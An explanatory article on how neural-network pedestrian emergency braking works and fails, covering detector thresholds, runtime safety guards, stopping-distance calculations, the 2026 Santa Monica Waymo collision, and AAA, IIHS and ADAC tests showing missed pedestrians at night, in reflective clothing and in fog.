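# Safety of Neural-Network Braking for Pedestrians: Detection Failures, Emergency Braking and Runtime Guards

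## How a car decides to brake for a pedestrian

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver, or the system doing the driving, has not reacted enough. Pedestrian AEB does this when the collision would be with a person on foot. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines AEB in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule written to make it compulsory on new light vehicles. The definition has three parts: a warning to the driver, automatic braking if the driver does not respond, and extra braking force if the driver brakes too weakly. According to the rule, 6,272 pedestrians died in US motor vehicle crashes in 2019, 17 percent of all motor vehicle deaths.

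Before a car can brake for a person, it has to detect that person in its path. Increasingly, a neural network does this. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, often millions, and training sets those numbers by running the program on labeled examples and correcting its mistakes. Nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a pedestrian from a mailbox, which is much of the reason it is difficult to show that such a system is safe.

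### From radar echo to brake pressure

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete design of SMIRK, a pedestrian AEB system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, but its code is open, so anyone can follow a single braking event from start to finish.

SMIRK is designed to work on rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian present. These conditions are called its operational design domain. Radar detects an object ahead and tracks its motion relative to the car. Ordinary code then computes the time to collision, which is the time until the car and the object meet if both keep moving as they are. When that falls below 4 seconds (about 78 meters away at 70 km/h), the software passes the latest camera image to the detector, the neural network that finds pedestrians.

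SMIRK's detector is a version of YOLOv5, an open-source network. It divides the image into a grid, and each grid cell proposes boxes that might contain an object, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards duplicates, leaving a box around each supposed pedestrian. SMIRK treats a box with a score above 0.448 as a pedestrian.

SMIRK then checks the detection. Another neural network compresses the image and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the network trained, and SMIRK rejects it. Hand-written rules also reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. If the detection passes these checks, a brake module signals the car to brake. In the published version, it always requests full braking.

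SMIRK uses two neural networks to process the camera image, and the rest is conventional code. In other systems built in stages, the detector is almost always a neural network, while the collision estimate and brake logic are more often formulas that an engineer can read.

SMIRK uses its radar for tracking. A system that takes positions from a camera needs its own tracker, software that links detections in successive images into one object with a position and a speed. Nguyen, Rahman and Morris (2022), in *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks*, built a braking system on a real car without a tracker. A webcam fed images to YOLOv5 and to a second network that estimated distance. A conventional controller turned distance and speed into brake commands, sent over the car's internal data network. From about 8 m/s (18 mph), the car stopped roughly 4 meters from the pedestrian instead of the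 intended 5, and the brakes engaged and released in rapid succession. Nguyen and colleagues think noisy distance estimates probably caused both problems. Commercial AEB mostly combines radar with cameras, partly to get steadier detections than one sensor can give, according to the engineering-software company MathWorks.

After a brake request arrives, the brakes need a moment to build pressure, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. The same request can also slow different cars by different amounts. In the same road test, an identical opening command slowed the real car and its simulated counterpart differently.

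### Who drives, and how the software divides the work

The same detector failure can have different consequences in two cars if only one has a human driver. SAE International, an engineering body, classifies driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes AEB from that scale because AEB intervenes only for a moment and the human remains the driver throughout. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, including avoiding crashes.

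A driverless car brakes for most pedestrians without using an emergency function. It detects someone approaching a crossing, predicts that they will step out, and plans to slow down. The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) describes five software functions for this: localization (finding the car's own position), perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and control. Engineers call this design modular because each function has its own output that they can inspect. Zoox adds a separate collision check, which uses its own perception to determine whether the planned path is safe.

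An end-to-end design removes most of those divisions. A single network, trained as a whole, maps sensor data to a path or directly to a driving command. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) worked with one such network, TransFuser v6, in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. It takes in camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and predicts the points the car should drive through and its target speed, which are converted into throttle, brake and steering commands. Training can carry through whatever information helps, including cues that no engineer thought to put on a list of objects. But failures are harder to locate. When a modular system fails to brake, an engineer can check whether its object list included the pedestrian, but a pure end-to-end policy may have no such list, leaving the missing brake command as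 the only visible symptom.

In practice, many designs fall between modular and fully end-to-end driving. The robotaxi operator Waymo has moved from many specialized modules toward a few large models, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against the "black box" of pure end-to-end driving. Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise. One network fuses the sensor data into explicit objects and long lists of numbers that only the next network can use. The next network generates the path, and a separate layer in the car verifies it. The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a platform that runs an end-to-end stack alongside a safety-certified stack with its own perception and planning. All of these are companies' descriptions of their own products, and neither Waymo nor Zoox reports how often its check intervenes.

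A "learned controller" is a neural network whose output sets the braking or the planned path, whether it receives a list of detected objects or raw camera images.

### Missed detection and false braking

A braking system can fail in two basic ways: the detector can fail to report a real pedestrian or obstacle (a missed detection), or the car can brake when the scene does not require it (false braking).

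In its May 2025 recall, Zoox said that a vehicle that was stopped or moving very slowly might, in rare cases, move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). A Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco made the opposite error in April 2024, when its software wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle approaching from behind and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle then hit the back of the vehicle, according to another document in NHTSA's recall files.

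Reducing missed pedestrians tends to increase false reports, and vice versa, because the detector outputs a score and someone must choose the score at which the car reacts. Suppose a pedestrian in deep shade scores 0.40 and a traffic cone scores 0.50. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, the car ignores the person and treats the cone as a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would detect the person, but also every other object that scores between 0.35 and 0.448. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448 to meet the rate of false reports they would tolerate, which was one per 1,000 images.

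At that rate, a detector running all the time at ten images a second would produce a false report every 100 seconds. SMIRK calls its detector only when radar already shows something on a collision course, which removes most of the opportunities for false reports. The requirements also allow the detector to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 meters. Images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses someone in one is likely to miss the same person in the next. Five misses in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the roughly two in a million expected if misses were independent. To limit repeated misses, a further requirement is that in 99 percent of five-image runs, the detector may not miss any pedestrian in more than one image.

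*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a braking rule that usually waits for a threat to persist over several lidar scans, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car. Each extra scan leaves the car less distance to stop, so the rule brakes at once for an object that is already close and blocks enough of the path.

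Even a check added for safety can make a car more likely to miss a pedestrian. SMIRK tests for unfamiliar images to prevent false braking, and once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it. It could therefore keep rejecting a real pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in the training data. Only better information, from a better network or an additional sensor, can reduce false braking and missed pedestrians at the same time.

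The right balance between missed pedestrians and false braking depends on whether a human is driving. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian to be the more serious hazard in itself, with a high risk of death, but noted that a human driver can still brake. False braking can also kill, and they thought the driver would be unable to counteract it. A driverless car has no driver to brake when the detector misses a pedestrian, so a threshold that suits driver-assistance AEB may be quite wrong for it.

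### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Engineers verify ordinary software by writing down what it must do, breaking that into smaller requirements, and checking each piece of code against its requirement. This works for much of a braking system. "Call the detector when the time to collision is below 4 seconds" is a complete instruction, and a tester can check whether the code obeys it for every possible input.

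The detector has no equivalent specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a 2017 paper on the main safety standard for car electronics, raises the question, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A SMIRK camera image has 360,960 pixels. A complete specification would have to state, for every combination of values those pixels can take, whether a pedestrian is present and where. People recognize one another but cannot write such a rule. The paper offers a partial rule, that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. A rule like that can be used to reject false detections, but it cannot find a pedestrian the network missed.

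*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that the training images cannot serve as the specification, because training fits the network to those same images. Good performance on them therefore does not show how the network will handle a pedestrian it has not seen before. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that perception cannot be fully verified and that tests of it are generally incomplete.

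Developers can set statistical targets and test the network on data that was not used to train it. SMIRK is required to detect upright pedestrians of any size or appearance. Its detector was trained on three simulated human figures, and an independent team verified it on three others, including a child and a construction worker. A good result is evidence of how well it detects those figures in that simulated daylight, but provides little evidence of how well it would detect a person in a wheelchair or under an umbrella. The requirements do not cover people who are sitting or lying on the road.

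The safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming fault, but a network can miss a pedestrian even when every component is working. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, where the system works as designed but the design is inadequate. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. It finds the fullest guidance in a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, but concludes that the standards together still leave gaps.

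### A second check while the car drives

If testing cannot rule out a missed pedestrian, the car can also carry a runtime guard, a separate check that runs while the car drives and can change or replace the controller's command. Its monitor checks whether the network's input, output or plan can be trusted, and the guard can then issue a warning, correct the command or override it. The guard that Pan and colleagues built sends a warning when its own lidar finds a relevant object in the car's planned path. The design by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that its rules allow. For example, if the network requests gentle acceleration and the pedestrian rule requires at least half braking, the car brakes at half force and keeps the network's steering if that is within limits. A hard-brake override is a command for strong braking that takes precedence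 over the controller. Because the guard also relies on thresholds to detect danger, it can miss a pedestrian or brake unnecessarily, and an override makes unnecessary braking as forceful as the brakes allow.

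## Working out how early the car must react

A car that has detected a pedestrian still needs room to stop. The distance has two parts. First there is a delay, L, while the software processes the sensor data and decides to brake and the brakes build pressure. During that time the car holds its speed, v, and covers a distance of vL. Then it slows down. At a constant deceleration a, it takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

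d = vL + v²/(2a)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 meters ahead and stays in the car's path. The car is traveling at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) and starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds, an illustrative figure. It then decelerates at 7.5 m/s², the value *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) assumed for a simulated car. The car travels 4.2 meters during the delay and 4.6 meters while braking, so it stops after 8.8 meters, with 1.2 meters to spare.

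At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car travels 6.9 meters during the delay. It needs another 12.9 meters to stop, but only 3.1 remain. Each meter of braking reduces the square of the speed by 2a, so the speed at contact is √(v² − 2a(D − vL)), where D is the distance at which the pedestrian appeared. That comes to 12.1 m/s, or about 44 km/h. The car has slowed by only 6 km/h when it hits the pedestrian, whereas the slower car would have stopped in time.

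### Time to collision and required deceleration

The time to collision is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the closing speed. For someone crossing the road, the closing speed is the car's speed, so a pedestrian 10 meters ahead is 1.2 seconds away at 30 km/h and 0.72 seconds away at 50 km/h.

To stop in time, the car must start reacting while the time to collision is still at least d/v, which equals L + v/(2a). With the values above, that is 1.1 seconds at 30 km/h, 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 70 km/h. A time to collision that is long enough at 30 km/h can therefore be too short at 70 km/h.

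SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, begins checking the camera image 4 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian, which is 78 meters away at 70 km/h. With the assumed delay and brakes, the car needs 35 meters to stop from that speed. The other 43 meters give the system about 2.2 seconds to find the pedestrian and confirm the detection. On a road so slippery that the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it would need 104 meters to stop, so even an instant detection at 78 meters would come too late.

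Required deceleration is the least constant braking that still avoids contact. Setting the stopping distance equal to D and solving for a gives

a = v²/(2(D − vL))

For the pedestrian at 10 meters, the required deceleration is 6.0 m/s² from 30 km/h, which the example car can manage. From 50 km/h it is 31.6 m/s², more than four times the car's maximum. If vL is as large as D, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes act, so no deceleration is enough.

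A braking system can continuously recompute the required deceleration, with L as whatever delay remains. The requirement rises quickly until the car brakes. With no delay left, a car at 30 km/h needs 3.5 m/s² to stop within 10 meters. If it starts braking half a second later, it needs 6.0 m/s². Waiting for another sensor reading to confirm a detection therefore reduces the distance left for braking, by 1.4 meters for each extra tenth of a second at 50 km/h.

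Both measures assume that the software has already detected the pedestrian. It can't compute a time to collision for a child hidden behind a van. When she appears, the first value it computes may already be too low for the car to stop in time.

### The highest speed from which the car can stop

An engineer can also turn the question around and ask how fast the car may go, given how far ahead it can reliably detect a person. Setting vL + v²/(2a) equal to the detection range D gives a quadratic equation, v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0. Its positive solution is the safe speed:

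v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a range of 10 meters and the values above, this is 9.1 m/s, or about 33 km/h.

The range to use in the formula is often much shorter than the range in a sensor's specification. Bansal and colleagues used the formula to set a speed limit for Perception Simplex, a guard that brakes for obstacles the main detector has missed. Their simulated lidar reached 100 meters, but their safe speed was only 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), from which the car can stop in about 21 meters. The limit was this low because they counted only the range at which they could prove that their detection method would find an obstacle 0.75 meters high, which they took as the height of the back of a sedan.

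They also allowed only 0.01 seconds of delay, for computation. If the delay were half a second, to allow time for the brakes to respond as well, the same range would support only about 52 km/h. Their guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. A pedestrian walking toward the car shortens the available distance during both the delay and the braking. One who comes out from behind a van may first be visible at a few meters, however long the lidar's range is on an open road.

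### Speed, delay and grip

The table varies one quantity at a time for the pedestrian at 10 meters. A lower deceleration represents a road with less grip. The values are illustrative.

| Delay and deceleration | Speed at contact, from 30 km/h | Speed at contact, from 50 km/h | Highest speed that stops within 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 7.5 m/s² (the example) | stops | 44 km/h | 33 km/h |
| No delay, 7.5 m/s² | stops | 24 km/h | 44 km/h |
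| 0.25 s, 7.5 m/s² | stops | 35 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 0.75 s, 7.5 m/s² | 13 km/h | 50 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 1.0 s, 7.5 m/s² | 24 km/h | 50 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 0.5 s, 5 m/s² | 12 km/h | 46 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 0.5 s, 3 m/s² | 21 km/h | 48 km/h | 23 km/h |

From 50 km/h, grip makes little difference to this collision. The car has only 3 meters left in which to brake, so losing more than half its braking power raises the contact speed by 4 km/h. Delay matters more, since halving it lowers that speed by 9 km/h. When the pedestrian is visible from far away, grip matters more than delay. At 70 km/h, braking accounts for 25 of the 35 meters the car needs to stop.

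Approach speed matters most in either case, because the distance covered during the delay grows in proportion to speed and the braking distance grows with its square. At 50 km/h, a 10 percent longer delay adds about 3.5 percent to the stopping distance, 10 percent weaker braking adds about 7 percent, and driving 10 percent faster adds 17 percent.

The row with no delay shows the best result any hard-brake override could achieve. Even if the guard instantly detected the pedestrian and applied full braking, the car would hit them at 24 km/h, because it needs 12.9 meters to stop and has only 10. An override can shorten the delay and make the car use all its available grip, but it cannot make up for the car arriving too fast. A safety case for the override therefore also has to cover the speed at which the car approaches places where people may be hidden.

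### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the fullest public account, the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, into the path of the Waymo. The car, which had no passengers, was traveling at 17 mph on a dry road in daylight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

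Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the pedestrian as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. According to Waymo, the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's crash report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the speed as 6 mph and says the car was within its operational design domain. So far, only Waymo has reported a contact speed; the NTSB account does not include one.

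If those figures are right, the car detected the child and braked hard but still hit her. Assuming a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the car needed 3.4 meters to slow from 17 to 6 mph and would have needed about half a meter more to stop.

We can estimate what would have happened at a different approach speed without knowing how hard the car braked. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Here that amount was at least 17² − 6², or 253, which is the square of about 15.9. A car approaching at 15 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. At 25 mph, the speed limit where the collision happened, the same braking from the same point would have slowed the car to no more than about 19 mph when it hit her. But a faster car also covers more ground before its brakes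 act, which would raise that figure. These are rough estimates from rounded speeds, and a car going at another speed would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

They also treat her as a fixed obstacle, but she was moving. She came from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. Slightly earlier or harder braking might have let her get clear even if the car had not stopped.

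The difference between 15 and 17 mph matters because the collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 meters) past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. A car going 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB account gives no speed for the car inside the slower zone. The car had just turned left from a stop sign, so it may still have been gaining speed there.

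NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation on January 28 to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to an elementary school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about, according to its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026). The notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also describes the SUV as double-parked, but the later NTSB account, which draws on video, places it in the queue for the stop sign. Police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*. That may affect who was at fault, but children do cross like that outside schools, and a car can be programmed to expect it.

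NHTSA said it would examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. It also asked Waymo in writing how the company maps school zones, how it determines their speed limits, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The answers would show whether the software slows the car because it is near a school at drop-off time, but they are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

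Neither agency has announced a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it released its account on March 3. A November 9 Reuters report on a separate inquiry, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome.

### What the human-driver comparison assumes

Waymo argues that the collision shows the benefit of its system. It says a peer-reviewed model indicates that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

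The claim is plausible as a statement about reaction time. If the modeled driver also approached at 17 mph and braked as hard as the car did, then the driver slowed to 14 mph by braking over 1.2 meters instead of 3.4. The 2.1-meter difference means the driver started braking about 0.28 seconds later. A person might well need that much longer than a computer to respond to a child running out.

The 14 mph figure is very sensitive to the assumed delay before the driver brakes. If the modeled driver braked 0.16 seconds later, they would hit the girl at the full 17 mph. If they braked 0.28 seconds sooner, they would hit her no faster than the car did. Waymo's post gives neither the reaction time nor the braking strength used in the model, so readers cannot check whether 14 mph is too high or too low.

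The larger assumption is the approach speed. "In this same situation" appears to mean that the human arrives at the SUV at the same 17 mph and starts to respond only when the child comes into view. The comparison then measures who brakes better once the emergency has begun. It leaves out what a careful driver might have done in the preceding seconds, on seeing a school, a line of stopped cars and children on the sidewalk. Under the same assumptions about braking, the modeled human, slower reactions included, would have stopped in time from somewhere between 12 and 14 mph. (The range reflects a delay for the Waymo car of anywhere from zero to half a second.)

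Many human drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. Someone driving at the 25 mph limit, with the modeled human's delay, would have hit the girl at close to full speed, so the comparison understates Waymo's advantage over that driver. It also doesn't show that a driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of the school would probably not have hit her at all.

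## Finding the conditions in which pedestrians are missed

According to Waymo, its car in Santa Monica detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. Detectors often do worse, and may report a pedestrian late, intermittently or not at all. Testers can reproduce most of the causes of these failures on a track with a dummy.

From outside the car, a missed detection is hard to tell from a failure to brake for a pedestrian the car has detected. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a test report by the US motoring club AAA, a Tesla Model 3 made five daytime runs toward a crossing dummy in ordinary clothing. It warned the driver every time but never applied its emergency brakes. In three runs, the car slowed by itself just enough to avoid the dummy after the driver released the accelerator. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about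 26 km/h. The warnings suggest that the car's detector had probably found the dummy. A car that neither warns nor brakes has more likely missed the person, but confirming that would require its internal logs.

### Darkness and glare

A detector relies on differences in brightness and color between neighboring parts of the image. At night, a person in dark clothes differs little from a dark road, and random sensor noise can be as large as the difference. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. Low-beam headlights point downward, so they light a distant pedestrian's legs before the rest of the body. Glare from oncoming headlights or a low sun overexposes part of the image, and if the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, people in the shadows look even darker. In all these cases, the detector's confidence score for the person drops and may stay below the threshold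 until the car is much closer.

AAA ran its night tests with low beams and no street lighting. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) toward an adult dummy crossing at 5 km/h. In the same test in 2019, with earlier versions of the same four models, all 16 runs ended in a collision at full speed, with no warning. The newer cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs when it wore ordinary clothing. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy.

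| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Accord began braking between 11.2 and 11.7 meters away in every daytime run and never came closer than 2.4 meters. In five night runs, it braked at 9.9 and 8.9 meters in two and avoided the dummy, did not brake in two others, and in the fifth braked at 5.9 meters and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. That collision is unsurprising, since a car needs 6.3 meters to stop from 40 km/h even at a deceleration of 1 g.

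More light helps some cars brake for pedestrians, but unevenly. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from the 2023 model year for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h at night while an adult mannequin crossed. The testers combined four outfits and two crossing directions with three levels of street lighting: none, 10 lux, and the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends at crosswalks. These tests used low beams. Two more conditions paired high beams with black clothing, for a total of 26 conditions with up to three trials of each.

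With the mannequin in black and no street lighting, the Honda CR-V did not slow on low beams but lost 40 percent of its speed on high beams. The Mazda CX-5 lost 30 percent on low beams and 68 percent on high beams. Lighting the crosswalk to 10 lux barely changed the Mazda's speed reduction (31 percent), but 20 lux raised it to 84 percent. The Subaru Forester avoided hitting the mannequin in black every time. Across all 167 trials, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its runs, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent. These figures depend on the mix of conditions, and the testers cut a condition short when a car repeatedly failed or succeeded, so they are not estimates of how often the cars miss people on real roads. The results are, however, consistent with earlier research on crash records, cited by Kidd and Spivey, that found no benefit from pedestrian AEB on unlit roads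 at night.

### Clothing

Reflective material sends headlight beams back toward the car. This makes a person easier for a driver to see, but a camera may record a few very bright bars with little visible between them.

One of the IIHS outfits had reflective strips 3 centimeters wide at the joints and along the limbs, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognize a walking person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin wearing it in any trial, under any lighting. The Honda also did not slow for a mannequin in a reflective running jacket, although under street lighting it slowed for the same mannequin in plain black or white. The Subaru's only collision in 53 trials was with the mannequin wearing the strips.

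The jacket improved the Mazda's braking in one lighting condition and worsened it in another, so a test in only one would have given the wrong answer for the other. With no street lighting, the jacket raised the car's average speed reduction from 30 to 53 percent, but at 20 lux the jacket lowered it from 84 to 62 percent.

AAA dressed its dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear. The clothing did not worsen the cars' performance by day. At night, the Accord, which had avoided the dummy twice when it wore ordinary clothing, gave no warning and hit it at full speed in all five runs. The Malibu and the Tesla did better than they had with ordinary clothing, so the total for the four cars rose from 12 avoided collisions to 13. The total therefore doesn't show that the Accord stopped reacting to the dummy.

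ADAC, the German motoring club, published a night test of six cars in October 2026: a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. It first drove each car at various speeds toward an adult dummy and a child dummy without high-visibility clothing. ADAC took the highest speed at which each car avoided a collision as that car's reference speed for the scenario, then changed the dummies' clothing.

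Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that all six cars avoided an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Almost all of them reacted far too late or not at all to an adult in the standard reflective workwear of construction workers, paramedics and police. All six braked for a child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes coped with a child who wore reflective clothing and carried a school bag. Even the Mercedes sometimes warned late or braked too little to prevent contact with the adult in workwear.

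Each car had already avoided the same collision at the same speed, so darkness, speed and weak brakes cannot by themselves explain the failures. Something about the new outfit delayed or prevented the reaction. But the reference speed was also the car's limit, so a small delay was enough to cause a collision. The example car from the previous section can just stop within 10 meters from 33 km/h. If it reacts a quarter of a second later, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. A car that reacted late in ADAC's test may therefore have lost only a little of its ability to detect people, while one that never reacted lost all of it. ADAC does not report how many cars reacted late and how many never reacted. In the child's case, it also appears to have changed both the clothing and the bag at once.

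As ADAC points out, the cars can't be ranked by this method, because each is tested at its own reference speed. A car that fails at its reference speed of 60 km/h when the dummy wears workwear might still be safer at 30 km/h than a car that passes at its reference speed of 30 km/h.

Nobody has established why the clothing has this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems "may have viewed" the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a human form. ADAC's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, though its spokesman called this a conjecture in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. ADAC also thinks the fault lies more in the software that classifies the sensor data than in the sensors. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that ADAC did not determine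 the cause for any individual car, and that the six included both camera-only cars and cars with radar.

Reflective strips low on the body would explain why the workwear led to failures and the vest did not. But they can't explain every result, because the Honda CR-V did not respond to a mannequin whose only reflective clothing was a jacket, and three of AAA's four cars did no worse when the dummy wore reflective trousers. A shortage of training images showing people in such clothing at night could produce similar failures. An engineer with access to the detector could distinguish between these explanations by moving the strips up and down the body and recording the confidence score each time. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing because it judges that the safety gained from being visible to human drivers far outweighs the safety lost when automatic braking fails.

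People can also defeat detectors deliberately, for example by wearing specially designed patterns.

### Hidden, distant and small pedestrians

When a parked car hides someone's legs, the detector has to recognize a person from the head and shoulders, and its confidence score drops. Detectors can also miss people in crowds, because many of them discard any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one, on the assumption that both show the same object. If one pedestrian is standing partly behind another, the software may delete the second person as a duplicate. If someone disappears from view completely, the tracker predicts their position for a short time and then drops them. If they reappear after that, the system has to confirm them again.

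In ADAC's test, a child dummy in dark clothing ran out from behind a parked car, and every car handled it. Because ADAC had chosen a speed for each car at which it would succeed, the test does not show how much the parked car reduced the speed each system could handle.

Pedestrians farther away occupy fewer pixels, because a person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. Suppose a camera has a 50-degree horizontal field of view and its image is shrunk to 640 pixels across before it reaches the network. At 78 meters, where SMIRK begins detection at 70 km/h, an adult 1.75 meters tall is 15 pixels high and a child 1.10 meters tall is 10. The finest grid in YOLOv5, SMIRK's detector, has cells 8 pixels wide, so the child is only slightly taller than one cell.

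The child reaches 15 pixels only at 49 meters. If the detector needed 15 pixels, it would find the child 29 meters closer than the adult, which is 1.5 seconds later at 70 km/h. That would use up most of SMIRK's 2.2 seconds for finding and confirming a pedestrian. Higher resolution gives the network more pixels but takes more computation, which can add delay.

### Unusual postures and carried objects

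Most people in training images are upright and walking or standing. Someone who is crouching, lying down, sitting in a wheelchair or carrying a large box has a different outline, and the training images may include few examples like it. Radar has a related weakness with people who are standing still or sitting. They do not produce the recognizable echo pattern of a walking person, whose arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso. Auto-Medienportal, a German motoring news service, describes test dummies that move their legs in step with their walking speed to reproduce this pattern.

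ADAC found one such failure in 2025 when it tested the automatic reversing brakes of ten cars. According to Auto-Medienportal's *Der ADAC sieht Nachholbedarf bei rückwärtigen Notbremsassistenen*, a Mercedes E 220 whose system was otherwise reliable missed a dummy sitting on a ride-on toy car behind it. This is a reason to test forward systems with a dummy in the same posture, but it doesn't show how they would perform, because reversing brakes often use different sensors.

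### Bad weather and dirty sensors

Fog scatters light, so contrast falls quickly with distance. Raindrops on the windshield distort the camera's view. Lidar pulses bounce off droplets, which weakens the echo from a real object and can add false echoes. Radar gets through fog much better, but ice or snow on its cover can interfere with it.

In April 2026, ADAC tested six cars at 30 km/h in an indoor weather hall, with a crossing pedestrian dummy and, separately, a stationary vehicle. The overall scores in Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo* range from 92 percent for a Mercedes CLA to 38 percent for a BYD Seal, but they combine the two targets, so they do not measure pedestrian detection alone. In dense fog, most of the cars failed to recognize the crossing pedestrian. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes* reports that a Nio EL6 with radar, lidar and cameras reacted inadequately or not at all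 once visibility fell below 20 meters. The example car needs 8.8 meters to stop from 30 km/h, so at 15 meters of visibility it could still stop for a pedestrian it detected promptly.

The cars also differed in whether they warned the driver of a problem. The BYD barely reacted in heavy rain and dense fog and gave no sign that its system had stopped working. A Subaru Impreza warned the driver that visibility was limited and switched its system off in an orderly way, which ADAC considered exemplary. Dirt can also block the sensors. In an older test described in ADAC's *Pkw-Notbremsassistenten*, a VW gave no warning when ADAC completely covered its lidar sensor, whereas a Subaru with two cameras did warn when something blocked their view.

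### Detections that come and go

A pedestrian whose score hovers around the threshold appears in one image and vanishes in the next. Flickering delays any system that waits for several detections before it brakes. Suppose the system needs three detections in a row. If the detector finds the person in 90 percent of images, that takes 3.7 images on average. If it finds them in 60 percent, it takes 9.1. At ten images a second and 40 km/h, the car travels another 6 meters in the meantime. (This treats the images as independent. Because misses cluster, very long waits are more common.)

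An object's label can also change, and some trackers then restart its history and their estimate of where it is going. This happened before an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

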